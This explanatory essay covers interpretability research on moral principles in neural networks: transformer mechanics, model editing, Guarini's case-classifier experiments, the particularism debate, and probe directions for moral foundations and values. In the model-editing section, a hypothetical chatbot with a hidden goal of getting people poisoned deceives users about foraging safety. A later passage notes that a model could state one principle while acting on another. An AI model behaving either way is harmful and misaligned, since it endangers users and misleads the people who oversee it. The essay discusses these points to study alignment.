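# Representing normative principles inside a trained neural network and editing them after training

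## Weights, activations and normative principles

A large language model is a neural network that continues text by computing, from the words so far, a probability for every word that might come next. If a user asks about cheating on an exam, a current model will answer that cheating is dishonest. It computes this answer from billions of numbers that an automatic training procedure adjusted. No programmer wrote the answer, or any rule that implies it, into the software. Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems behave as people intend, ask whether those numbers contain anything that deserves to be called a moral principle, and whether an engineer could replace one principle with another after training. They use tools from interpretability, the study of what goes on inside networks, and distinctions from moral philosophy.

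### From text to hidden states

Almost all current language models are transformers, a design that researchers at Google published in 2017. A transformer first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a long list of numbers, called a vector, for each one. This starting vector doesn't depend on context, so "bank" gets the same one whether it means a riverbank or a financial institution (an example adapted from Beckmann and Queloz's *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, 2025).

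The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, often several dozen. Each layer has an attention part and a feed-forward part, and each part adds its result to the vector instead of overwriting it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research, set this out as two steps. If h stands for the vectors that enter a layer, then, leaving aside a rescaling step:

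h′ = h + Attn(h), and then h″ = h′ + MLP(h′)

Attn is the attention part, MLP ("multi-layer perceptron") is the feed-forward part, and h″ goes on to the next layer. The vector at any depth therefore equals the starting vector plus everything the layers have added so far. These intermediate vectors are called hidden states, or activations. There is one for each token at each layer, so a 20-token sentence in a 32-layer model produces 640.

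Attention moves information between positions in the text. Each layer runs many attention "heads" in parallel. For every token, a head multiplies the hidden state by three matrices to get a query, a key and a third vector that carries content. It then compares the current token's query with the keys at that position and all earlier ones, turns the scores into shares that sum to one, and adds in the content vectors in those proportions. In the sentence "She had promised to drive him, but she cancelled," a head at "cancelled" can bring in information from the position of "promised". From then on, the hidden state at "cancelled" can reflect a broken promise rather than, say, a lapsed subscription. Because attention in these models draws only on the current and earlier positions, only the last token's hidden state can draw on the entire text, and researchers often use it to represent the whole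 text.

The feed-forward part works on each position separately and computes W₂σ(W₁h + b₁) + b₂. The matrix W₁ makes the vector h much wider, a simple function σ filters the result (the original design sets negative entries to zero), and the matrix W₂ returns it to its original size. According to Beckmann and Queloz, this step combines what attention has gathered, such as "Golden Gate" and "Bridge", and adds associated knowledge, such as that the bridge is in San Francisco. They also say that these parts contain more than two thirds of a language model's parameters.

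After the last layer, one more matrix converts the final hidden state into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the scores become probabilities. At its most basic, a language model's moral judgement is a difference in these probabilities, such as a higher probability for "wrong" than for "fine" after "Breaking that promise was".

The matrices in all these steps are made of weights, which stay the same from one text to the next, while the hidden states are new each time. Beckmann and Queloz conclude that the weights encode whatever a network has learned, because they dispose parts of the network to activate in response to certain inputs. The activations then show what was learned. A lasting principle would therefore have to be encoded in the weights, but a researcher who wants to observe it in use will mostly look at hidden states.

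### How the weights get their numbers

Training starts from arbitrary weights. In pretraining, the procedure shows the network a stretch of text, checks how probable the network made the token that came next, shifts every weight slightly in the direction that makes that token more probable, and repeats. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open-source models, describes pretraining some of them on about 22 trillion tokens, followed by about 1.9 trillion tokens of more carefully curated data with the same objective. Much moral material enters during pretraining, since ordinary writing is full of people praising, blaming and excusing one another.

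Fine-tuning is any further training that starts from the weights pretraining produced. Supervised fine-tuning keeps the prediction task but uses a small set of example answers. *Controllable AI* (2026) describes it as eliciting and formatting abilities more than teaching new ones. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own answers and the procedure adjusts the weights to raise a numerical reward. The reward may come from an automatic check, such as whether a program passes its tests, or from human preferences between answers. Developers rely heavily on human preferences to shape moral behaviour. Ripa and Davies (2026), in *CounterMoral*, a study of editing moral judgements, object that a reward of this kind encodes many values at once and leaves all of them implicit. Some developers also train on written statements of the principles they want. Even then, training changes a very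 large number of weights by very small amounts, and nobody can point to a single place where a given principle, such as a rule about promises, is stored.

When training ends, the developer saves the weights, and from then on the software only reads them. A conversation produces new hidden states, and a long prompt can change the answers substantially, but the next conversation starts from the same weights. People therefore call the weights fixed, though the developer can still change them by resuming training, and so can anyone else if the company has released them for download.

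Resuming training on all the weights of a large model takes a lot of computation. LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which Edward Hu and colleagues at Microsoft introduced in 2021, takes less. It leaves an original weight matrix W unchanged and trains two thin matrices, A and B, whose product is added to W, so for an input h the layer computes Wh + BAh instead of Wh. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million weights. With a "rank" of 8, A has 8 rows and B has 8 columns, and together they hold 65,536 weights, or about 0.4 per cent as many. Removing BA restores the original model exactly. Although A and B are small, their product acts on every text that passes through the layer, so a LoRA adapter trained on promises may also change answers about tax law.

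Model editing has a narrower aim, to change a model's output on chosen inputs and leave everything else as it was. The standard demonstration edits a model so that it places the Eiffel Tower in Rome instead of Paris. *How model editing could help with the alignment problem*, an older forum post, warns that deleting the facts a goal relies on does not delete the goal. If a chatbot had somehow acquired the goal of getting people poisoned, scrambling every fact it has about poisonous mushrooms would not remove that goal. The chatbot could still pursue it by telling users that foraging is easy and that the official cautions are a conspiracy. Similarly, changing a single moral judgement does not necessarily change the principle behind it.

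### Verdicts, values, principles and frameworks

"Keep a promise unless breaking it helps at least three more people" is a principle. If keeping the promise helps k people and breaking it helps b, the principle requires keeping it when b − k is two or less, but not when b − k is three or more. Suppose Mara has promised her brother a lift to the airport, which helps one person. If three stranded hikers need the car instead, the difference is two and she must drive her brother. If four hikers need it, the difference is three and she no longer has to.

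The principle's scope is promises, so it doesn't apply to theft or flattery. It has an exception for cases that reach a threshold. It doesn't account for how badly each person needs the help, and it leaves open whether Mara must break her promise for four hikers or merely may.

"Mara ought to drive her brother" is a verdict, a judgement on one case, with no threshold or exceptions. It is consistent with the promise principle when there are three hikers, but equally consistent with "always keep promises" and "put family first". Reversing the verdict changes the answer only in that case, whereas changing the principle's threshold from three to five changes the answer in every case where the difference is three or four, including cases nobody has thought of yet.

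A verdict with general wording is easy to confuse with a principle. One entry in the data set that Ripa and Davies built takes the sentence "Keeping promises demonstrates reliability" and replaces the last word with "self-rigidity". The sentence mentions no particular promise, and they regard broad entries like this one as a test of overarching moral principles. But it only puts a new label on a kind of act. In that respect it is closer to a verdict, because nobody could work out from it what Mara should do, with three hikers or with four.

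A value is something worth promoting or respecting, such as honesty or keeping faith with people, without a rule for when it prevails. OpenAI explains in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that "be honest" is a good value but not a complete decision procedure. Honesty can conflict with warmth, for instance, so the Model Spec, OpenAI's public document on how its models should behave, has to address white lies. Under the Spec, the model should be polite but stop short of a white lie that could amount to flattery and work against the user's interest. This ruling makes honesty part of a principle because it settles what the model should do when the two values conflict.

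Ethical frameworks are families of principles with a common basis. In deontology, an act is right or wrong according to whether it follows a moral rule or duty, whatever the outcome. Utilitarians judge an act by how much it adds to the well-being of everyone it affects, while virtue ethicists judge it by the character it expresses. Care ethics gives priority to the needs of particular people and the relationships between them. The promise principle combines frameworks by stating a duty that a head count can override, which philosophers call threshold deontology. A strict utilitarian would reject the threshold of three, since any gain in total well-being would justify breaking the promise.

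Researchers who look for moral content in networks often take their categories from psychology, which already has questionnaires and labelled collections of text. In 1992, Shalom Schwartz proposed ten basic values: self-direction, stimulation, hedonism, achievement, power, security, conformity, tradition, benevolence and universalism. He arranged them in a circle, with compatible values next to each other and conflicting ones on opposite sides, so power and achievement are across from universalism and benevolence. Moral Foundations Theory, which Jonathan Haidt and colleagues developed, traces moral judgement to intuitive concerns about care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity, with liberty as a later candidate. Neither list of values contains anything equivalent to "unless" or "at least three" in the promise principle, so researchers who find benevolence in a network have not yet found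 a principle about when to be benevolent.

### Why change a principle after training

Moral norms differ between societies and change over time, but a trained network's weights stay fixed. Ripa and Davies give this as a main reason for editing moral judgements. They hope that one base model could serve several cultures, with targeted updates for each, and that a shift in norms would not require a new round of human feedback. This assumes that somebody has the standing to decide which norms a given population should get.

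Developers have a more immediate reason, since they keep revising their own documents. The October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) began with definitions and a "chain of command" for ranking conflicting instructions, followed by specific principles. On 29 October 2026 the company reorganised the document around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* justifies the change on the grounds that models taking more consequential actions need good judgement in situations their instructions do not address. The revision also added guidance on using context and retired most of the detailed style rules, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). Microsoft had published its own rulebook that September,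 as Constantin notes in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (2026).

It is debatable how much changed under the new headings. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the two versions and found them similar in philosophy and in practice. In Mowshowitz's reading, the new version still consists of deontological rules of action, whereas Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models emphasises character and virtue. But a section headed "love humanity" disappeared, and the principle that a model should control the side effects of its actions moved from "root" level, which neither users nor developers can override, to "user" level, where a user can set it aside by saying so. Mowshowitz also relays an assessment by Claude Opus that this move makes no functional difference, given what users could already do. As written, the principle still covers the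 same subject but has a wider exception, and a list of verdicts would not show that kind of change.

Revising the document does not change the model's weights. OpenAI says the document is written primarily for people rather than for the model, and acknowledges that its models do not fully reflect it. Training can lag behind a revision. It can also teach a model to give the right answers for unintended reasons, and the model may then behave in ways the developers did not want in situations unlike those in training. A company that revises its document after training a network therefore has to find out whether the network contains the old principle, whether anyone can read it there, and whether a new one can replace it.

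## Whether a network that judges moral cases must contain a principle

Anyone searching a network for an old principle first has to consider that the network might judge moral cases well without containing any principle. Philosophers debated this possibility using very small networks, long before language models could discuss ethics. The argument against principles is that a neural network can learn to sort acts correctly into right and wrong from training that supplies only examples, never a moral rule, so moral competence needs no principles.

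### Particularism and the appeal to networks

People who accept that conclusion are moral particularists. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016), generalists hold that morality is best understood in terms of principles, and particularists deny this. In *Moral Particularism and the Role of Imaginary Cases*, Jackson (2016) claims that there are few or no true moral principles and that people can judge well without them. A network can provide evidence only about the second claim, which concerns competence, because nothing inside it could show which principles are true.

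Jonathan Dancy, the best-known particularist, starts from holism about reasons, the view that any consideration could be a reason for an act in one context and no reason, or a reason against it, in another. For example, a remark's humour is often a reason to make it, but if the remark is also offensive, its humour may be no reason to make it, and in some settings is a reason to keep quiet. Generalists reply that this variation may itself follow a rule. Kant arguably thought that a person's happiness counts in favour of an act only when the happiness and the means to it are consistent with the moral law. This is a principle, even though it makes the moral relevance of happiness depend on context.

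Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith challenged particularists to explain how anyone learns right from wrong. Their *Ethical Particularism and Patterns*, first published in 2000, opens with a broken promise that seems wrong, then right when we find out that breaking it saved a life, then wrong again when we find out that many more people died as a result. People learn from a limited number of such cases and then judge new ones. Jackson, Pettit and Smith argued that this would be impossible unless right acts had something in common that learners could pick up.

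*Can a Particularist Learn the Difference Between Right and Wrong?* (Dancy, 1999), a reply published before the argument it answers, denies that the similarities we learn from must be of a kind only a generalist can accept. Dancy suggested neural networks as a possible mechanism for this learning. According to *Case Classification, Similarities, Spaces of Reasons, and Coherences* (Guarini, 2013), the hypothesis was that networks might apply what they had learned to new cases without general principles of any kind. The rules of arithmetic that networks follow are not moral rules.

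The weak point is inferring what the trained network contains from what the trainer supplied. Children get very few grammar lessons and still acquire a grammar. Training on examples could likewise produce a principle that nobody supplied, and the only way to find out is to look inside the network.

### Guarini's networks

Guarini, a philosopher at the University of Windsor in Canada, trained neural networks to judge moral cases in a series of experiments published between 2006 and 2013. *Artificial Moral Agents (AMAs)* (Wallach, 2007) describes the first. Guarini trained a small network on 22 cases, such as Jack killing Jill and saving innocent lives (permissible) or Jack killing Jill and making a lot of money (impermissible), and then tested it on 38 more. The network classified the new cases fairly well, but it could acquire a bias for or against one sex unless the training set showed Jack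 and Jill doing exactly the same things.

A later version, the Moral Case Classifier, has 57 units: eight for input, 24 hidden units, 24 "context" units that hold a copy of the hidden ones, and one for output. In every case either Jack or Jill kills the other or allows the other to die, and a list of 14 phrases supplies motives and consequences. The network receives one phrase at a time. If x is the vector for the current phrase and h₀ is the hidden state left over from the phrases before it, a network of this type computes:

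h = f(Wx + Uh₀ + b), and then y = g(v·h + c)

Training sets the weights W, U and v and the constants b and c. The simple functions f and g keep the results within a fixed range. After the last phrase, h represents the whole case. Guarini trained the output y towards 1 for permissible acts and −1 for impermissible ones.

The most useful cases were contrast cases, which are alike except in one respect. Guarini took them from Judith Jarvis Thomson's 1971 thought experiment about abortion, in which you wake up connected to a famous violinist who will die unless he can use your kidneys for nine months. Some people think that you may disconnect yourself, because this only allows the violinist to die, but that abortion after rape is wrong because it is killing. Guarini imitated this view, without endorsing it, by labelling allowing someone to die as permissible when this frees someone from an imposed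 burden, and killing for the same result as impermissible. *Moral Case Classification and the Nonlocality of Reasons* (2013) reports on 59 training cases and 267 test cases, including four training cases and 33 test cases of each of these two kinds. The network gave the intended verdict on every case of both kinds.

The network would give the same verdicts if it treated "killing to escape a burden" as a single item with its own label, so Guarini tested the parts of the case separately. For "Jack kills Jill" with no motive or consequence, which was not a training case, the network output "impermissible". He then replaced the verb with a vector the network had never been given, so that Jill did something unspecified to Jack and gained freedom from a burden, and the network output "permissible". It looks as if killing counts against an act, freedom from a burden counts in its favour, and killing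 outweighs freedom from a burden when both are present.

Analysis of the hidden units supported this. Each of the 326 cases is a point in a space with 24 dimensions, one per hidden unit. Principal component analysis first finds the axis along which these points vary most. The permissible cases fell on one side of zero on that axis and the impermissible cases on the other. Killing, revenge and the suffering of many innocents moved a case towards the impermissible end, while self-defence, freedom from a burden and the relief of extreme suffering moved it towards the permissible end. There would be no reason to expect such regular shifts if each case were represented as an indivisible item.

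One case turned up in an odd place. Jill kills Jack to escape an imposed burden, and so avoids nine months in bed and an invasion of her privacy. The network classified this as impermissible. Guarini then measured how far the case lay from the centre of each group, using the Mahalanobis distance, which treats a gap as smaller in directions where the group is already widely spread:

d² = (h − μ)ᵀS⁻¹(h − μ)

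Here μ is the group's average and S is its covariance matrix, a measure of spread. By this measure the case was closer to the permissible group. Guarini's explanation is that freedom from a burden outweighs killing in the weights that produce the hidden state (W and U), while the reverse is true in the weights that produce the output (v). Each feature has the same direction in both sets of weights, and only the amounts differ.

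### Contributory standards

Guarini reads these results as contributory standards. If "killing is wrong" is a total standard, Jack did wrong in killing Jill, whatever else is true of the case. If it is a contributory standard, killing counts against an act, but self-defence may outweigh it. The philosopher W. D. Ross defended a similar view of duties in 1930.

One way to formalize this is to let each feature i contribute an amount cᵢ and call an act permissible if the total is above zero. In the strictest version, every cᵢ is constant. Guarini defends a weaker version, in which context can change the size of cᵢ but not its sign, if certain background conditions hold. For instance, a killing may count more heavily against the killer if it was planned, and a promise that you cannot keep may not count at all. Dancy accepts that a feature can have a default sign, but thinks that other features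 can cancel or reverse it and that nobody could state a standard for when this happens.

Some holists go further and deny that features count for or against an act, even by default. Guarini objects that we would then be "massive lookup tables", with a separate entry for every case and nothing to apply to a new one. He argues against Dancy's milder view by comparing three ways of freeing people from a cave when a large man is stuck in the only exit: killing him, gravely wounding him, or asking him to make an effort. All three may be permissible, but killing him is morally much more like wounding him than like asking him, which is hard to explain if saving everyone has reduced the moral weight of the killing to zero.

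The network is weaker evidence than the geometry suggests. Guarini calls the analysis preliminary and accepts that another measure of distance might give different similarities. He also trained the network on verdicts for partly described cases, because it learned much faster that way, and this may have led it to process the phrases separately.

Guarini concedes that the network cannot explicitly represent reasons or offer them to itself or anyone else. Its standards are implicit in the weights. Another system might make those standards explicit, though it could make mistakes.

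### What a particularist can reply

A particularist can point out that Guarini chose the 14 phrases, so the network never had to pick out what matters in a situation, which for many particularists is the central moral skill. Guarini gives the example of "Jack rapes Jill" and "Huey enslaves Dewy", which have no surface feature in common. Someone with the concept of autonomy can see that both acts violate it, but the network cannot infer this.

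The philosopher Paul Churchland gave particularists a different account of what networks learn, which Tsu (2020) uses in their defence in *Is Moral Perception Essentially Rule-Governed?*. On this account, a network compares a case with a prototype, a cluster of features that typical members of a category more or less share. Because not every member has all the features, no strict rule covers the category. Jackson, Pettit and Smith respond that "has enough of these features" is itself a pattern that could be written as a long list joined by "or". Tsu answers that such a list ignores degrees, since two acts can both satisfy it even though one is a far more typical wrong than the other. This is a fair objection to a plain list, but a weighted sum of features handles degrees easily and is close to what Guarini thinks the network computes. The remaining disagreement is largely about whether such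 a formula should be called a principle.

Tsu also argues that principles would need too many exceptions. A promise counts in favour of keeping it unless somebody coerced you into making it, but a coerced promise still counts if the coercion was meant to protect innocent people. It also doesn't count if you promised to strangle your friend's neighbour's cat, or if the person you promised has asked you not to keep it. Even a finite list of exceptions could be too long for anyone to use. Guarini agrees that a standard must be short enough to reason with if it is to guide people. But Guarini (2010) points out in *Particularism, Analogy, and Moral Cognition* that machines have different limits. The operating system Debian 4.0 had over 200 million lines of code, enough to fill about 1,000 volumes, and computers ran it without difficulty. So a network could contain a principle too long for any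 person to read.

A particularist could accept all of Guarini's measurements and still deny that the standards play any part in producing the network's verdicts. The philosopher Andy Clark treats moral rules as summaries of past judgements, and Tsu accepts rules of that kind because a summary does not determine the judgements it summarises. "Killing counts against an act" could be Guarini's summary of what the network does, with nothing inside the network that corresponds to it and produces the verdicts.

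### Two rules for the same promises

This suspicion is related to the rule-following problem, which Saul Kripke set out in his 1982 book on Ludwig Wittgenstein. Suppose you have only added numbers below 57. Your answers fit addition, but they also fit a rule that matches addition when both numbers are below 57 and otherwise gives 5, so they don't settle which rule you were following.

The same thing can happen with promises. Suppose an engineer trains a network on a thousand verdicts, and in every case keeping the promise helps exactly one person, as Mara's lift helps her brother. The engineer labels the cases by the principle "keep a promise unless breaking it helps at least three more people than keeping it". In these cases, that means breaking the promise must help at least four people. Two other rules therefore give the same thousand verdicts. One requires breaking the promise to help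 at least four people, and the other requires it to help at least four times as many people as keeping it. The three rules can give different verdicts when a promise helps more than one person.

| Helped by keeping | Helped by breaking | At least three more | At least four | At least four times as many |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | keep | keep | keep |
| 1 | 4 | need not keep | need not keep | need not keep |
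| 2 | 4 | keep | need not keep | keep |
| 2 | 5 | need not keep | need not keep | keep |

The engineer could test the network on promises to two people, but other rules would agree on those cases too and differ on others. Even in Guarini's small set of features, if any combination of the 14 motives and consequences can occur, there are 2 × 2 × 2¹⁴ = 65,536 possible cases. Training on 59 of them leaves more than 65,000 verdicts open, and there are more than 2⁶⁵⁰⁰⁰ ways to fill those in.

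Most of these are absurd, and training favours some over others, but it may not favour the one the trainer had in mind. When Guarini's first network treated Jack and Jill differently, it had picked up a pattern that its examples did not rule out. Researchers have since created this ambiguity on purpose by training a language model on cheese preferences that fit two different values. Assuming that a network follows the simplest rule does not help much either, because a rule that is short in English need not be simple for a network to compute.

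### Four requirements for an explicit principle

Good verdicts are therefore not enough to show that a network explicitly represents a particular principle. Four further things are necessary.

1. Researchers can decode it. They must be able to read the principle from the weights or hidden states, including whatever distinguishes it from its rivals. For the promise principle, this means finding the difference between the two head counts and the threshold of three. A signal for "promise" or "wrong" would fit all three rules in the table.
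2. The model acts on it. Anyone who had gone by the distances between hidden states would have expected Guarini's network to permit Jill's killing of Jack, and the output was the opposite. If researchers alter what they have decoded, the verdicts should change to match.
3. It covers new cases in its scope. The network should apply the principle to promises that help two people or forty, and to unfamiliar wordings.
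4. Engineers can change it separately. Raising the threshold from three to five should change the verdicts that depend on it and leave verdicts on theft alone. Guarini's network offers no obvious way to do this sort of thing. To add the concept of autonomy, he considered redescribing all the relevant training cases and training again, and he was very doubtful that a handful of new cases would be enough.

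A lookup table shows why all four matter. Anyone can read a table that lists the thousand training cases with their verdicts, but it contains no threshold and has no entry for a promise that helps two people. A table with a row for every pair of head counts up to a million would cover such cases, but it still would not contain a threshold that anyone could change. Changing its verdicts to match a threshold of five instead of three would mean rewriting nearly two million rows. Changing a single row is easy, so an engineer's ability to change one verdict easily is no evidence of a principle.

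People who follow a rule without being able to state it are a harder case. English speakers say "a big red ball" and find "a red big ball" odd, but few could explain the rule for ordering adjectives. The rule shapes what they say, and they apply it to things they have never described before. Their inability to state it doesn't matter, because decoding only requires that somebody can read the rule. But linguists infer the rule from what people say, so rival rules remain possible. Nobody can locate the rule in a speaker's brain, or reverse it without changing the rest of the person's English. Speakers therefore meet the requirements on action and new cases, but nobody has shown that they meet the other two.

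A language model that judged promises consistently could be in the same position. If researchers failed to decode a principle from it, or to change one separately, that would not prove that it had none. Unlike Guarini's network, a language model can also state a principle when asked. But the statement is more output from the same network, and a model could state the rule about three more people while its verdicts followed the rule about four.

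## Values as directions in activation space

Most researchers who look for moral content in hidden states have started with values such as honesty or loyalty, which are simpler than principles, and have assumed that each value corresponds to a direction in activation space.

In a small language model, the space of hidden states may have 2,048 dimensions. According to the linear representation hypothesis, which Kiho Park, Yo Joong Choe and Victor Veitch formalised in 2024, a network encodes a concept as a direction in this space. If w is a vector of length one that points in the direction of honesty, and h is the hidden state for some text, the dot product measures how much honesty is at stake:

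w·h = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + w₂₀₄₈h₂₀₄₈

Researchers usually compare two directions by the cosine of the angle between them. The cosine is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite. Two random directions in 2,048 dimensions are nearly perpendicular, and their cosine is typically about 0.02 above or below zero. A cosine of 0.2 is therefore unlikely to arise by chance, even though it is small.

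*How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) points to two precedents. In 2016 Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues found a gender direction in word vectors, and in 2024 Andy Arditi and colleagues found that a single direction controls whether a chatbot refuses a request. Neither result shows that networks encode moral concepts as single directions. A network could instead encode a concept along a curve or in several directions, and a search for one direction would then find only part of it.

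### Three ways to find a direction

Principal component analysis, which Guarini used on the hidden units of a small network, needs no labels. A researcher applies it to the hidden states for many phrases about acts, such as "Should I steal?" and "Should I help?". If the acts differ mainly in how wrong they are, the axis of greatest variation should be a moral one.

The difference between means requires two contrasting sets of texts, say honest and dishonest ones. It is the average hidden state of the positive set minus the average hidden state of the negative set:

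v = mean(h⁺) − mean(h⁻)

A linear classifier, or probe, learns from the same two sets. It computes the probability that a text belongs to the positive set as σ(w·h + b), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns any number into a probability. Training adjusts w and b until the probabilities fit the labels. The points where w·h + b = 0 have a probability of one half and form a boundary between the two sets. Researchers take the boundary's normal vector w, which is perpendicular to it, as the direction.

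A two-dimensional example shows how the methods behave. Suppose the honest texts have an average hidden state of (2, 1) and the dishonest ones an average of (0, 1). The difference is (2, 0), or (1, 0) when scaled to length one. The second number cancels out because its average is the same in both sets. A new text at (1.5, 4) scores 1.5 for honesty, and would score the same with any other second number. If the two sets are equally large and equally spread out in every direction, a probe will also have the direction (1, 0), with its boundary halfway between the two averages.

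Principal component analysis may not find the direction that separates the two sets. The gap between the two averages adds 1 to the variance of the first number. If the first number varies little within each set, and the second reflects how formal a text is and has a variance of 3, the main axis is (0, 1), which measures formality.

Now suppose that every honest text is also polite, and that politeness adds 1 to the second number. The honest average becomes (2, 2), the difference becomes (2, 1), and the direction tilts by about 27 degrees, to (0.89, 0.45). An extremely polite lie at (0, 6) now scores 2.68, higher than a blunt truth at (2, 1), which scores 2.24. A probe's direction would tilt too, because politeness helps distinguish the two sets. Researchers try to prevent this by matching the texts so that they differ only in the value, but surface cues can still mislead a probe.

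### One moral direction in BERT

The first moral direction in a transformer came from BERT, a 2018 Google model that fills in missing words. In *Large Pre-trained Language Models Contain Human-like Biases*, Schramowski, Turan and colleagues (2021) adapted the method used to find the gender direction. That method starts from pairs of opposites, but few acts have a clear moral opposite, so they chose verbs ranging from "smile", "cuddle" and "thank" through "eat" and "travel" to "torture" and "murder".

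They put each verb into ten questions, such as "Should I …?", "Is it okay to …?" and "Is it polite to …?". The main text gives 54 verbs, but the supplement lists 64. They averaged the sentence vectors for each verb and computed the principal components of these averages. They took the first component, which accounted for 25.64 per cent of the variance, as the moral direction m. A phrase with vector u gets the score u·m, scaled so that "kill people" scores −1.

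To compare these scores with human opinion, Schramowski and colleagues put 117 yes-or-no questions to 29 people in Darmstadt and to 234 people from ten countries recruited online. They converted the share of "yes" answers to the same scale from −1 to 1. The correlation with BERT's scores was 0.78 for the Darmstadt group and 0.79 for the online group.

| Act | BERT | Darmstadt | Online |
|---|---|---|---|
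| Killing people | −1.0 | −1.0 | −0.8 |
| Killing time | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Greeting my friend | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Helping old people | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Eating meat | −0.6 | 0.0 | 0.8 |
| Having a gun to defend myself | −0.7 | −0.7 | 0.0 |

The score reflects more than the verb, since "killing time" scores as harmless. In a separate test on 966 sentence pairs that differ in a detail, such as whether someone shoots at a paper target or at a person, the acceptable sentence scored higher in 84 per cent of pairs.

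But the direction depends on the choice of verbs. When Schramowski and colleagues repeated the procedure with three random sets of common English verbs, the correlations with human ratings were 0.64, 0.60 and −0.01. With a fresh set of clearly good and clearly bad verbs, the new component correlated with the original at 0.92. So the method is stable if someone has first chosen acts that contrast strongly. The direction may also partly measure how nice an act sounds rather than how moral it is. Smiling and cuddling are pleasant but not obligatory, and greeting a friend scores far above helping old people.

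The studies from 2026 instead take hidden states from models that generate text, one layer at a time, and mostly contrast labelled sets of texts rather than use principal components. When Reblitz-Richardson tried principal components on the differences between paired sentences, the first component accounted for only 8 to 11 per cent of the variance and classified texts poorly. More importantly, these studies extract a separate direction for each of several values, which makes it possible to test whether these directions are all the same good-or-bad axis.

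### One axis or several

If a network had only a good-or-bad axis, its directions for loyalty, fairness and care would coincide. Chelsea Schein and Kurt Gray hold a similar view of people, arguing that moral judgements largely come down to perceived harm. In Moral Foundations Theory, by contrast, loyalty and sanctity are concerns in their own right.

In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) looked for five moral foundations in 14 Llama, Qwen and Mistral models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They used a GPT model to expand an established set of one-sentence scenarios to more than 200 per foundation, along with a control category of breaches of social convention. They computed differences between mean activations at every layer, then tested the resulting vectors on Reddit posts that people had labelled by foundation.

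In all seven models that had only been pretrained, each foundation's posts scored higher on its vector than posts about social norms did, at least at the best layer. But the scores overlapped heavily. In a typical model, a random post about authority scores higher on the authority vector than a random post about social norms about 61 per cent of the time. For loyalty the figure is 56 per cent, and guessing would give 50. These figures are somewhat optimistic because Yu and colleagues chose each vector's layer by how well it separated these same posts.

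The results vary considerably by layer. In the pretrained version of Llama-3.1-8B, about a third of the layers put the two groups in the wrong order. After instruction tuning, the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, the share fell to 4 per cent. Yu and colleagues also used sparse autoencoders, separately trained networks that rewrite each hidden state as a sum of a few features. The features closest to the foundation vectors were in the middle layers of the Llama models, but near the beginning and the end of one Qwen model. Some features were narrower than a foundation. Within care, for example, there was one for physical suffering and another for emotional distress.

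All five foundations could differ from social conventions only because they involve more harm, so comparing the foundations with each other is a better test of whether there is a single harm axis. In the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, posts about sanctity and authority were 0.82 standard deviations apart, while posts about loyalty and authority were only 0.07 apart. Loyalty and authority stayed close in all 14 models. Most models had roughly three clusters, with care and sanctity each on their own and the other three foundations together. Unpleasant wording probably doesn't explain the vectors, because on a standard sentiment measure the loyalty scenarios scored more positive than the social conventions and the authority scenarios scored more negative.

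Reblitz-Richardson directly measured the angles between the directions for different moral foundations in three models from the OLMo family. The main model has about a billion parameters and 16 layers. The data set covers six foundations, including liberty, with 40 machine-written sentence pairs for each. Each pair has one moral and one neutral sentence, matched for length, structure and topic. Probes trained on 32 pairs per foundation classified nearly all the rest correctly. At layer 7, the cosines between the six probe directions ranged from 0.19 to 0.33 and averaged 0.26, an angle of about 75 degrees.

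From this average, one can work out how much of the six directions a single shared axis could capture. For n directions with the same cosine c between every two of them, the share is:

(1 + (n − 1)c) / n

With n = 6 and c = 0.26, this is 2.3/6, or 38 per cent. It would be 100 per cent if all six directions were identical and 17 per cent if they were perpendicular. The 38 per cent figure is the strongest evidence against a single good-or-bad axis, because it shows that the foundations' directions have something in common but most of their content is not shared.

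The component that the moral foundations' directions share might have been a side effect of contrasting any kind of marked text with neutral text. To test this, Reblitz-Richardson built six non-moral probes the same way, for properties such as tense, topic and sentiment, and their average cosine similarity was only 0.013. It rose to 0.53 when all six used the same set of neutral sentences, because the common set shifted every direction the same way. The matched moral pairs avoid that problem. Nobody has yet checked whether the foundations share something moral or just the emotional charge that moral sentences tend to carry.

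The individual directions are less reliable than the angles between them. In a model with 7 billion parameters, Reblitz-Richardson computed each foundation's direction a second time, from five published scenarios per foundation. The old and new directions for care had a cosine of 0.19, and those for authority only 0.07. Directions for different foundations within the original data set, computed by the same method, had an average cosine of 0.41, so changing the texts altered the direction more than changing the foundation did. Five scenarios make a noisy average, but this result does not support the assumption that a model has a single care direction.

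### Whether the arrangement matches psychological theory

Schwartz's theory makes a more detailed prediction than Moral Foundations Theory, because it arranges values in a circle. In *Steering Geometry*, Abootorabi, Saghafian and colleagues (2026) tested this prediction using a version of the theory with 20 values instead of ten. They assembled about 26,000 examples, each with a question, an answer that expresses a value and an answer that is neutral about it. Most came from arguments that crowdworkers had labelled by value, with neutral answers written by a language model. For each value, they sampled 200 examples and extracted a vector with each of seven methods, including the difference between means.

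On a circle of 20 values, neighbours are 18 degrees apart, so the predicted cosine between two values s steps apart is cos(18° × s). This gives 0.95 for neighbours, such as caring for people close to you and concern for all people, and −1 for values on opposite sides. Abootorabi and colleagues subtracted the average of the 20 vectors from each one, computed the cosines for all 190 pairs, and compared their ranking with the predicted one. On the base version of Qwen3.5-9B, the rank correlation was 0.46 for vectors computed as the difference between means, 0.51 for a variant that uses a sparse autoencoder, and 0.22 for the raw hidden states, with no contrast between answers.

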